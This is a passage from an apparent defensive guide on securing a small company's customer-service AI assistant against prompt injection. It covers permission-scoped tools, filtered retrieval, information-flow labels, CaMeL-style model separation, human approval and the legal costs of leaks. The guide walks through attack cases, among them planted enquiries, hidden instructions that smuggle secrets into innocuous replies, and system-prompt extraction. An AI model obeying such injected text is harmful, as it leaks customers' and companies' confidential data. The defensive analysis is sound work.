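In a conversation with an authenticated customer, software should give the model only records that the customer may read and carry out only tool calls that the customer may make. If it does both, a direct injection can't get customers anything that they couldn't already get by using Tarnfield's systems themselves.

The argument is short. Imagine two versions of Tarnfield's database, $D$ and $D'$, which agree on everything Brandt may see but contain different prices for Ashby. Brandt's buyer sends the same message $m$ to an assistant connected to each. The model starts from the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to request any particular tool call. The tools return only what Brandt may see, which is the same in both versions, so the model again reads the same text. This continues until the reply, and therefore

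$$\Pr[\text{reply} \mid m, D] = \Pr[\text{reply} \mid m, D'].$$

The buyer can't learn Ashby's price from a reply that would have been just as likely if the price were different. This holds for any model and any message, including injections that nobody has invented yet. A deceived model can request any action, but the software carries out only what Brandt was entitled to do.

The argument needs five assumptions:

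- The login has identified the right customer.
- Ordinary software checks every route to the data, including document search, stored conversations and caches.
- The permissions recorded for each document and database row are correct.
- The system prompt and the model's training data contain nothing that the customer may not know.
- No tool's result depends on anything that the customer may not know.

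The Instagram takeovers show what happens when the login assumption fails. The assumption about tool results is easier to break without noticing. A rules engine that accepts or rejects proposed prices breaks it, as the gearbox buyer's ten questions showed. An error message that distinguishes a missing order from somebody else's order also leaks a little information.

The assumption about training data matters to companies that fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own documents. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people use such a model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. Under this rule, Tarnfield could fine-tune its customers' assistant only on material that all its customers may see.

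### Tarnfield's assistant, built twice

Tarnfield currently uses one service account that can read every database table. In a safer design, each tool runs with the logged-in customer's rights. The table shows what Brandt's buyer gets under each design after a fully successful injection.

| What the deceived model tries | With the shared service account | With Brandt's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Ashby's order | The order's details | "No such order" |
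| Print the contract-price table | Every customer's prices | Brandt's prices |
| Search for the internal pricing memo | The memo, if it is in the index | Nothing |
| Issue a quote for €1 | A quote for €1 | A quote at the price the rules engine sets |
| Type "you can have it for €1" | The sentence | The sentence, unless other software stops it |

The safer design starts with how the server creates the tools. In outline, the order tool looks like this:

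```
def tools_for(session):
    customer_no = session["customer_no"]     # the website set this at login

    def order_status(order_no):              # the model supplies only order_no
        token = issue_token(customer_no, scope="orders:read", minutes=5)
        with connect(token) as db:           # passes customer_no to the row rules
            return db.one("SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders "
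                          "WHERE order_no = ?", order_no)

    return [order_status]
```

The order tool takes an order number and has no parameter for the customer, so an injection can change the order number but can't name a different customer. The query itself has no customer condition either, because row rules like the PostgreSQL policy for contract prices add it.

The token is a delegated credential that lets the tool act for one customer, only for a stated purpose. This one allows the tool to read orders for five minutes. An attacker who steals it gets five minutes of access to orders that Brandt could read anyway. Short lifetimes also help when someone forgets to revoke access or revoking it fails. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month-long authorised attack on two live assistants for employees. The assistants used service accounts with excessive rights, and one kept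 its access to GitHub after the user had disconnected it.

Some part of Tarnfield's server still has to be able to issue a token for any customer. Tarnfield can keep that part small and give the model no tool that lets it choose the customer number passed to that part. The powerful account still exists, but it is now behind a few lines of code that a programmer can check.

Permission to change a record should cover only the fields that customers may change. PostgreSQL can enforce this by column:

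```
GRANT UPDATE (delivery_date, delivery_note) ON orders TO customer_assistant;
```

If the account has no wider permission from elsewhere, an attempt to change the price now fails, whatever the model writes. The quote tool doesn't need permission to change prices, because it takes a part number and a quantity, not a price. The rules engine calculates the price from Brandt's contract and stores it with the quote.

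The remaining problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the model can still type a false price. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of limiting an agent, two of which suit customer chat. In one of these, context minimisation, the model turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes the reply. If a car buyer's message contains an injection asking for a large discount, the model no longer sees the injection when it presents the offer. But the model may also lose a useful detail from the question.

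With the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order or to the password page. It never reads the results, so nothing in them can redirect it. Tarnfield could also have software show the price, so that the model couldn't write one itself. But the assistant would then handle only requests that somebody had anticipated, and a customer with an unusual problem would need help from a person.

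### Search results have to pass the same check

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define secure retrieval by requiring permission as well as relevance. For a question $q$ from user $u$, the search may return

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{and} \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\},$$

where $D$ is here the set of documents, $\theta$ is a minimum relevance and $P$ is the company's access policy. Software has to apply both conditions before the model sees any result, because Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it reads.

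They tested this in the laboratory on their own open-source software, using 300 invented documents belonging to three tenants (separate groups that share one system). Without the permission check, 98 to 100 per cent of questions about another tenant's documents returned some of them, as did 62 to 80 per cent of 90 prompt injections. With the check, no question or injection returned any. This result follows from the argument, so it mainly shows that the software implemented the check correctly. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

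If the software filters by permission only after the search, it can miss passages that the customer is allowed to see. Suppose the search picks the five best passages from everybody's documents and then removes those that Brandt may not see. If all five belong to other customers, Brandt gets an empty result even though a useful passage was in sixth place. When Arceo and Narsing tested filtering afterwards, the search found all the right passages in a collection of 100, a tenth of them in a collection of 1,000, and almost none in a collection of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the assistant would have been useless. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission during the search.

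A company can also keep a separate index for each group of users or put a gateway in front of the database, as *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes. Tarnfield would probably need only two indexes, one of public manuals for the customers' assistant and another for staff. It would then need per-customer filtering only for documents such as individual contracts.

All of these methods depend on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval, finds that fixed permission checks differ sharply from filters that learn what to block. Leaks quickly return when software has to infer permissions from ordinary language, or when the labels are imperfect. If someone at Tarnfield saves a memo about Ashby's discount in the folder of public manuals, the check will work as designed and let Brandt read it. Treating new documents as internal until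 an employee releases them would make this mistake less likely.

### The argument does not protect a salesperson's assistant

So far, the assistant has used the rights of the person trying to deceive it. With the planted sales enquiry, the instruction comes from Brandt, but the assistant uses the salesperson's rights. The salesperson may read every price, so the staff copy can follow Brandt's instruction to fetch them all without exceeding those rights. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about document search, where an attacker with few rights can plant instructions in a document that the user is allowed to open.

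David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model reading an enquiry from an unknown company would have an anonymous visitor's rights. It could summarise the enquiry and look up public product pages, but it couldn't open the contract-price table, so the planted instruction would gain Brandt nothing.

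Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reach a similar rule by asking who will read the result. If an assistant drafts a reply from Alice to Bob, it should use only documents that both of them may read, unless Alice agrees to share more. Their example shows why checking the draft isn't enough. Bob's e-mail asks for a meeting and contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant suggests 7 May. The reply looks ordinary to Alice, who sends it, and an output filter would have little chance of detecting the leak.

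Microsoft has built the fine-tuning half of this proposal into a product, Copilot Tuning. The e-mail rule would be harder on users. A salesperson writing to a customer often needs to consult the cost of a part without disclosing it, and the assistant could help with that only if the salesperson gave explicit consent.

The rules also work poorly for big batches. If one model reads enquiries from 50 companies, its rights shrink to what all 50 may see. Tarnfield can instead run the model separately on each enquiry and have it return only a category, such as "pump parts", or a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern. A malicious enquiry can then produce a wrong answer about itself but can't affect the results for the other 49.

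### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control makes such rules more precise by attaching a label to each piece of data. The label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data. When a program combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are the people who could read both:

$$\text{readers}(x \text{ combined with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

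Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the company's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex has an e-mail from Priya with sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet. A reply based on both e-mails can go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her e-mail, the assistant could send the reply. The check doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, and this example doesn't involve one.

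At Tarnfield, the permitted readers of Ashby's price would be Tarnfield's staff and Ashby. If the staff copy reads that price along with Brandt's planted enquiry, only Tarnfield's staff may receive anything derived from the two. Software would block an e-mail to an outside address. It would also block an image request to an outside server if Tarnfield's policy treats such requests as messages to the public, as Microsoft suggests for links to unapproved sites.

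Lahjouji and Colaco advise builders who can adopt only one advanced protection to choose this one. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets inferred by combining permitted data and secrets that emerge over several sessions. A lookup check examines one record at a time, whereas a label on Tarnfield's cost can carry over to any figure calculated from it.

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES stores untrusted text outside the main model's view. A second model with no tools can read that text and answer questions about it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists several limitations. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's data as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters the main model's view, FIDES treats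 the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text, which can block harmless work.

Choosing the labels also takes care. Microsoft and GitHub label issues and files from a private code project as trusted and those from a public one as untrusted. The same rule would fail at Tarnfield, whose sales database is private but full of text that strangers typed into a form, so the safe label for an enquiry there is private and untrusted.

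The record of where data came from must also still be available when the check runs. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes OWASP's Agent Control Standard as focusing on policy decisions and hooks, the points where software can intercept an agent's action. A hook provides a place to run the check but doesn't specify what information the check must receive. If Tarnfield's software has already lost the record that "€31" came from Ashby's row, a check on outgoing mail will have only the number to examine.

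### Keeping the planner away from strangers' text

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines such labels with Willison's 2023 proposal to separate two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program before seeing any outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answers as labelled values.

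If a Tarnfield salesperson asks for a summary of today's enquiries and wants it sent to a colleague, Maria, the program might be:

```
leads   = crm.new_leads(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these enquiries", leads)
email.send("maria@tarnfield.example", summary)
```

The enquiry that Brandt planted reaches only the quarantined model. Brandt can use it to tell that model to open the price table, but the model has no tool to do so, and the program contains no such step. The address is also fixed before anyone reads the enquiry. Brandt can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by putting a false claim or a phishing link in it, and Maria may believe what she reads.

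This protection does little for the customers' chat, where the attacker is the user. The privileged model takes the attacker's message as its instructions and writes a program to carry them out, so Tarnfield has to limit that program to Brandt's rights, as in the safer design above. The separation is more useful for the staff copy, where the person asking is honest and the attack is in the text the assistant reads.

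CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. For example, a program might send Brandt a greeting only if Ashby pays less than €34. The greeting's arrival would then reveal that Ashby pays less than €34, even though its text contains no secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that the interpreter can miss such dependencies, especially when they come from a branch that the program didn't take. It leaves the fix to future work.

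### What the separation costs in completed work

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. On AgentDojo, the test environment that includes the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injection within the scope of CaMeL's guarantees succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent, and the amount of text roughly determines what an operator pays for the model.

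The drop may be only seven points because AgentDojo suits CaMeL. An agent can plan nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks from the request alone, and only 6 of the 97 require it to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and all of them require such a change. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The table gives the range across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

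| Protection | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which sets rules for each tool call | 7–25% | 0–1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30–37% | 0.8–3.1% |

CaMeL scored zero partly because Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed program handles badly. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although CaMeL would normally do so in some of these cases. Even so, CaMeL does lose capability on any task whose steps depend on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that separating the two models does not solve the problem when the untrusted text itself specifies the steps.

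Much of customer service probably falls between these two tests. Looking up an order always takes the same steps, which an operator can write in advance. A complaint that refers to an earlier ticket, which refers to a replacement part, may need a new plan at each stage. Tarnfield could use a fixed program for routine jobs and pass the rest to a person.

Few attackers who adapt to these protections have been tried against them. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds agent-security tools, tested Progent in the laboratory with a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack they wrote specifically to fool Progent succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, though they admit that it may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many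 calls to a model.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a newer system that sacrifices less usefulness. It labels private records by where they came from and checks every attempt to write or share something. In one of the paper's attacks, an outsider asks an assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, so that handing over private data looks like teamwork. FlowSeal cut the leakage from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. It completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. This shows that checks outside the conversation needn't make an assistant much less useful. But Shim and colleagues tested personal assistants and left prompt injection out of the attacks they set out to stop, so their result doesn't show that FlowSeal would withstand a planted enquiry.

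### Closing the ways out

A company that can't separate its models can still restrict where data goes. Tarnfield's mail tool can take a customer's name instead of an address and look up the address on file. Its chat window can display replies as plain text, load no images from other servers and link only to Tarnfield's pages. These changes take little work and would have stopped several of the attacks on Salesforce's agents.

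Restrictions on where the assistant can send data work only while the list of permitted destinations is correct, as the expired $5 domain showed. They also can't stop a secret from leaking through the reply itself. If the attacker receives the reply, as Bob did, a date or the choice between two polite phrases can carry the secret. Tarnfield can remove that risk only by keeping the secret away from the model that writes the reply.

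### When a person has to approve

Many operators ask a person to approve refunds, account resets and outgoing mail. The reviewer can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated, but review is more useful for some of these actions than for others.

A refund is the best candidate for human approval because the approver can open the order, see what the customer paid and read the complaint. Software should first do the checks it does better, such as confirming that the refund is no larger than the payment and goes back to the same card. The approver then decides whether the complaint is believable, which software can't settle.

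Approval is weaker for resets, because the approver often sees the same evidence as the assistant, such as a message that says "I've lost my old mailbox." Sending the reset link only to an address already on file protects accounts better. For owners who have lost access to that address, Tarnfield could send warnings to every contact it has on file and wait a few days before changing anything.

A person approving an outgoing email can notice an unknown recipient or an attachment with 50 customers' details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user might miss data hidden in invisible characters. The approval screen should therefore list the recipient and the records that went into the message. Software has to compile that list, rather than the model, because a deceived model could describe the message falsely. Microsoft suggests showing where untrusted data came from and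 who would gain access.

The approver must also be someone other than the attacker, which rules out a confirmation button in the customers' chat. Even an employee's approval gets less reliable with volume. Microsoft writes that such approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance", but gives no figures. Reviewing fewer requests can catch more fraud. As a hypothetical example, suppose Tarnfield's assistant proposes 400 refunds a week and four are fraudulent. A manager who spends a minute on each needs almost seven hours, loses concentration, and catches two of the frauds. If software instead approves the ordinary refunds and passes on the 20 most unusual, including three of the frauds, the manager can spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, the manager would stop 2.7 frauds a week on average. The gain depends on the software picking out most of the frauds,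 and an attacker who learns its criteria will try to make fraudulent refunds look ordinary.

Requiring human approval also makes the assistant less valuable. If a person has to read every outgoing message, the assistant is effectively a drafting tool. It may still be worth buying, but the company should compare its price with that of other drafting tools.

### An order of work for a small company

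Tarnfield doesn't have a security team, so it should start with the measures that remove the most risk for the least work. An ordinary web developer can do the early steps.

1. List everything the assistant can read and do, and disconnect whatever its job doesn't require. A help bot with no customer records can't leak any.
2. Move keys, costs and margin rules out of the system prompt, and internal documents out of the index that the customers' assistant searches.
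3. Take the customer number from the login session in every tool, and delete any parameter through which the model could supply one.
4. Replace the shared service account with short-lived credentials for one customer at a time, and turn on row rules in the database. If the credentials are too much work at first, an account that can't bypass the row rules is already a big improvement.
5. Log in as one test customer and run each tool with another customer's record numbers. Repeat this test automatically before every release.
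6. Restrict writing to named fields, and let ordinary code calculate every price, refund limit and discount.
7. Show replies as plain text without outside images, and send mail and reset links only to addresses already on file.
8. When the staff assistant reads forms, tickets or e-mails from outside, take away its access to other customers' data. If the work needs both, remove its ability to send anything out.
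9. Ask an employee to approve the few actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and keep that number small enough for each one to get proper attention.
10. Log every tool call and raise an alarm when the checks refuse several in one session. David C points out that attackers usually need to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal one early. An honest customer may mistype one order number but rarely asks for ten that belong to others.
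11. Add injection filters and choose a model that resists attacks well, to reduce the misuse that remains.
12. Consider information-flow control or a CaMeL-style separation if the staff assistant has to combine strangers' text with confidential records. Try it on the company's own tasks first, because the loss of completed work could be anywhere from slight to total.

If Tarnfield can't manage steps 3 to 5, it should limit the assistant to public information. David C similarly advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

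## What does a failure cost in law and in customers' trust?

Tarnfield needs to know the consequences of a failure before it decides how much risk it can tolerate. It would have to repair the assistant and notify the people affected, and it might owe compensation or a fine. It could also lose legal protection for its secrets, and some of its customers might leave. The evidence is strongest for notification, because companies have to file public notices, and weakest for the loss of customers.

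### Who has to be told

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. If personal data leak, the company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk (Article 33). The company must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high (Article 34).

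The GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so these duties don't depend on how the attacker got the data. A company would have the same duties whether a stranger got a hundred customer records through a prompt injection or just by asking for them.

The duties depend on what leaked. Ashby's price of €31 is information about a company, so if the assistant reveals it to Brandt, the GDPR doesn't require Tarnfield to tell anyone. If the assistant leaks the name and mobile number of Ashby's buyer, Tarnfield might have to report it to the regulator, although Ashby would probably mind that leak less. If Tarnfield's contract with Ashby promises to keep prices confidential, it may impose duties for a price leak that the GDPR doesn't.

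The United States has no general federal law on breach notification, but every state has its own. Most of these laws list the kinds of data they cover, such as Social Security numbers and payment details. Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general about the Instagram takeovers on 5 June 2026, five days after discovering the breach. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) reports that Meta notified California, Maine and Vermont on the same day. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date for notifying users and records that Meta offered them no identity theft protection.

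The 20,225 victims are probably not all Americans, although ClaimDepot describes them that way. Meta counted 37 in Nebraska, and the Maine listing gives 30 in Maine. About 1 per cent of Americans live in those two states, so 67 victims there would suggest roughly 6,700 nationwide if the attackers chose accounts without regard to location. They didn't choose at random, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that many victims live outside the United States. If any live in the EU, the GDPR would be relevant.

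Meta hasn't published what the repair cost. Besides disabling the tool, it required a security check on every affected account. Sending the notices probably cost Meta very little. A smaller company may spend more on lawyers and on working out whose data the assistant disclosed. If Tarnfield logged every tool call with the customer number, it may be able to notify only three people; otherwise, it might have to notify everyone whose records the service account could read.

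### What regulators have punished so far

In December 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), fined Meta €251 million over a breach that Meta had reported in 2018. Attackers had accessed about 29 million Facebook accounts, including about 3 million in the EU and neighbouring countries. Of the fine, €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the system's design and default settings, and €11 million was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach.

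The case did not involve AI, and it took six years. The fine comes to about €84 per European account, but Tarnfield can't use that figure to estimate its own fine, because regulators consider a company's size and conduct. The division of the fine shows that a company that reports a leak promptly can still be liable for the design that allowed it. A service account that can read every customer's records would be hard to defend.

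Regulators have published less about AI assistants in particular. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews five years of the regulator's supervision of AI products. Its observations cover subjects such as transparency, children and automated decisions. The observation closest to prompt injection concerns data minimisation, the principle that a company should use no more personal data than a task requires. An assistant that can read only the current customer's records follows that principle. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that the regulator expects more cases involving AI agents.

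Canada's privacy commissioner upheld a complaint about ChatGPT in 2026 and considers the matter conditionally resolved, according to the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*. The investigation concerned OpenAI, not a company using a model to serve its customers. I know of no fine for a leak caused by prompt injection, so operators have to judge their risk from ordinary data breach cases.

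### Meta after June 2026

It is unclear whether Meta has relaunched the recovery tool, which it had promised to repair first.

The clearest regulatory action since the breach concerns account recovery in general. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) had been discussing complaints from locked-out users with Meta since February 2025. Complaints kept rising, and the commissioner opened a formal investigation on 28 April 2026. By then, the Instagram takeovers had been under way for eleven days, but Meta wouldn't discover them for another month. The investigation covered whether users could see their personal information, challenge its accuracy and learn how Meta handled it, but not whether account recovery was letting in the wrong people.

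On 3 December 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner published a letter in which Meta promised improvements within six months, such as making the way to recover hacked accounts easier to find. The investigation is on hold in the meantime. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the commissioner made no finding against it. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that the letter followed 60 complaints, and that users said they could not reach a human after their accounts appeared to be hacked and were then shut down.

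Canada's commissioner is therefore pressing Meta to make recovery easier. A clearer link to the recovery page does that without helping thieves, as long as Meta doesn't also ask for less proof of identity.

Victims may try to recover losses in court. In September 2024, long before the AI tool failed, Isgur (2024), in *Class Action Complaint*, accused Meta of breaking its own terms of service and privacy policy by letting hackers take hundreds of thousands of Facebook accounts. Someone who lost an Instagram account through the AI tool could make a similar argument. But the complaint contains only allegations, so it doesn't show whether such a case would succeed.

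Meta's advertising could also add to its legal risk. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* discusses the breach alongside a March 2026 post in which Meta said its AI could prevent account takeovers by detecting a new location, a changed password and edits to a profile. Consumer protection law in many countries covers misleading claims about a product, so a company takes on additional legal risk when it promises security.

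### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned wrong information given to a customer, not an attack. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

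In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

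Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused the customer a loss.

The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website was accurate, or should have to check one part against another.

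The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is weak as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) wrote that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have more success.

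The chatbot probably wasn't a large language model. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But Rivers's reasoning didn't depend on the technology. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees that reasoning as a small step from earlier law, which had focused on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. I expect courts elsewhere to reach a similar result for an honest customer, though perhaps for different reasons.

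The sum was small, but a model connected to the wrong policy document can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The airline had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon and then fought a claim for $880. As a result, its name is on the case that lawyers cite when a chatbot gets something wrong.

### When the customer made the bot say it

An honest customer and a manipulator may hold the same screenshot of a very low price. The fourth element, reasonable reliance, distinguishes them, because people can't reasonably rely on a statement they know to be false, and someone who tricked a bot into making it has every reason to know it is false. The fifth element, loss, may also distinguish them, because Rivers awarded what Moffatt had lost by believing the chatbot, and a manipulator who never spent anything has no such loss.

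The table applies Rivers's test to earlier cases in this reference and one hypothetical case. The answers are my interpretation, because no court seems to have ruled on a price obtained by prompt injection.

| Customer | Could they reasonably rely on the price? | Likely loss from relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The person who got a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 | No, they had instructed the bot to treat its replies as binding | None |
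| The British shop's customer with 80 per cent off | Doubtful after an hour of persuasion and a rejected code | Small, since the owner refunded the deposit |
| The BMW owner offered too much for a car | Probably, if the amount was plausible for the car | Whatever they spent because of the offer |
| A shopper shown a false price because a stranger planted an instruction in a review | Probably, if the price was plausible | Whatever they spent because of the price |

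The shopper's case is the most worrying for an operator. A stranger wrote the injection, so the operator can't accuse the shopper of manipulation. It would have to argue that it took reasonable care, which is difficult when it let its chatbot read unscreened reviews after years of public warnings about prompt injection.

The British case is harder to judge. Haggling isn't dishonest, and a customer who argues for an hour may sincerely believe that the bot can grant discounts. The bot's owner could cite the rejected code as evidence. Without it, a tribunal would have to decide what an ordinary shopper would have believed.

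A customer could instead claim that the chat formed a contract and demand the goods at the promised price. That would raise the related question of whether the buyer could have believed the company meant the offer. Rivers didn't need to consider this, because Moffatt's claim rested on wrong information about a refund.

Tarnfield can prepare for either claim. The assistant could state beside every price that only a numbered quote from the rules engine is binding. This notice has to be in the chat, since a correct page elsewhere on the website didn't protect Air Canada from liability. Tarnfield should also keep the conversation on its own server, because it will need to prove what the customer typed. The chatbot plugins that accepted forged messages could produce records that make a manipulator look like an honest customer.

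### Is a secret still a secret if the chatbot gave it away?

Trade secret law protects confidential information without registration. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires the owner to take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The EU's trade secrets directive has a similar test. Both laws allow reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is built by studying it.

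In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, tried to apply this law to prompt injection by suing a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court. Its complaint alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to steal trade secrets and build a copycat product. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the main target was the system prompt, which OpenEvidence considered one of its "crown jewels". No court has confirmed these allegations.

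Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence hadn't shown access to anything non-public, and that injecting prompts through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. Pathway's position has some force, since a public chatbot is meant to take questions, and a competitor may test a product as any customer can. The underlying difficulty, according to Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works*, is that a system built to respond to requests can be made to reveal confidential information through them.

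The alleged use of stolen credentials helps OpenEvidence's trade secret claim. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports the allegation that Pathway used medical credentials to get into the tool. If that is true, the interface wasn't simply public, and lying about one's identity to get in is hard to describe as a proper means of obtaining a secret. The owner of a website chatbot that anyone can use anonymously couldn't make this argument.

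The court never decided the question in this case. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped it "without prejudice", which leaves the company free to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing suit against Doximity. About a week later, OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

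The Pathway suit ended without resolving a question raised by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025): whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. The Doximity case remained, and both sides were still fighting it in late November 2025, when OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*).

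A rule in the system prompt against revealing the prompt is some evidence of reasonable measures, but a competitor's lawyer could point out that many live applications have leaked their prompts despite such a rule. A login, terms of use that forbid extraction and an enforced check on the data would be much better evidence. The law doesn't demand perfect security, so a company with those controls might keep its protection even after an unusually skilled attack.

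Tarnfield's contract prices could qualify as trade secrets, since a rival would pay to know them. But if Brandt's buyer just asked the assistant and learned that another customer pays less, Tarnfield would struggle to argue that this was theft. Even if Tarnfield sued and won, the court could award money or restrict how Brandt uses the information, but the buyer would still know about the lower price in the next negotiation.

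### Do customers leave?

No published experiment or survey appears to isolate how a leak caused by prompt injection affects customers' trust. Studies of ordinary data breaches or of unhelpful chatbots could suggest a range for the effect, but they don't show whether customers blame a company more when its own assistant discloses their data.

The Instagram takeovers caused a lot of anger. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) called Meta's rush to release the tool "a stunning level of incompetence". That is one commentator's opinion, and Techdirt's readers may be more critical of Meta than most Instagram users. The 60 Canadian complaints come from users, but they are about lockouts, many of which were unrelated to the AI tool.

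Instagram's user numbers also wouldn't show whether the failure cost Meta its users' trust. Techdirt puts the service at about 3 billion active accounts, so the 20,225 people in Meta's notice are about seven in every million. If all of them had left for good, the change in the total would have been too small to notice. People also stay on a social network because their friends are there, so they may distrust Meta and keep using Instagram. A business customer who can buy the same seal elsewhere has less reason to stay.

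Most companies are too small to measure the effect in their own figures. Suppose 5 per cent of Tarnfield's customers normally leave each year, and a leak raises that to 7 per cent among those it affects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, Tarnfield would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{(0.07-0.05)^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

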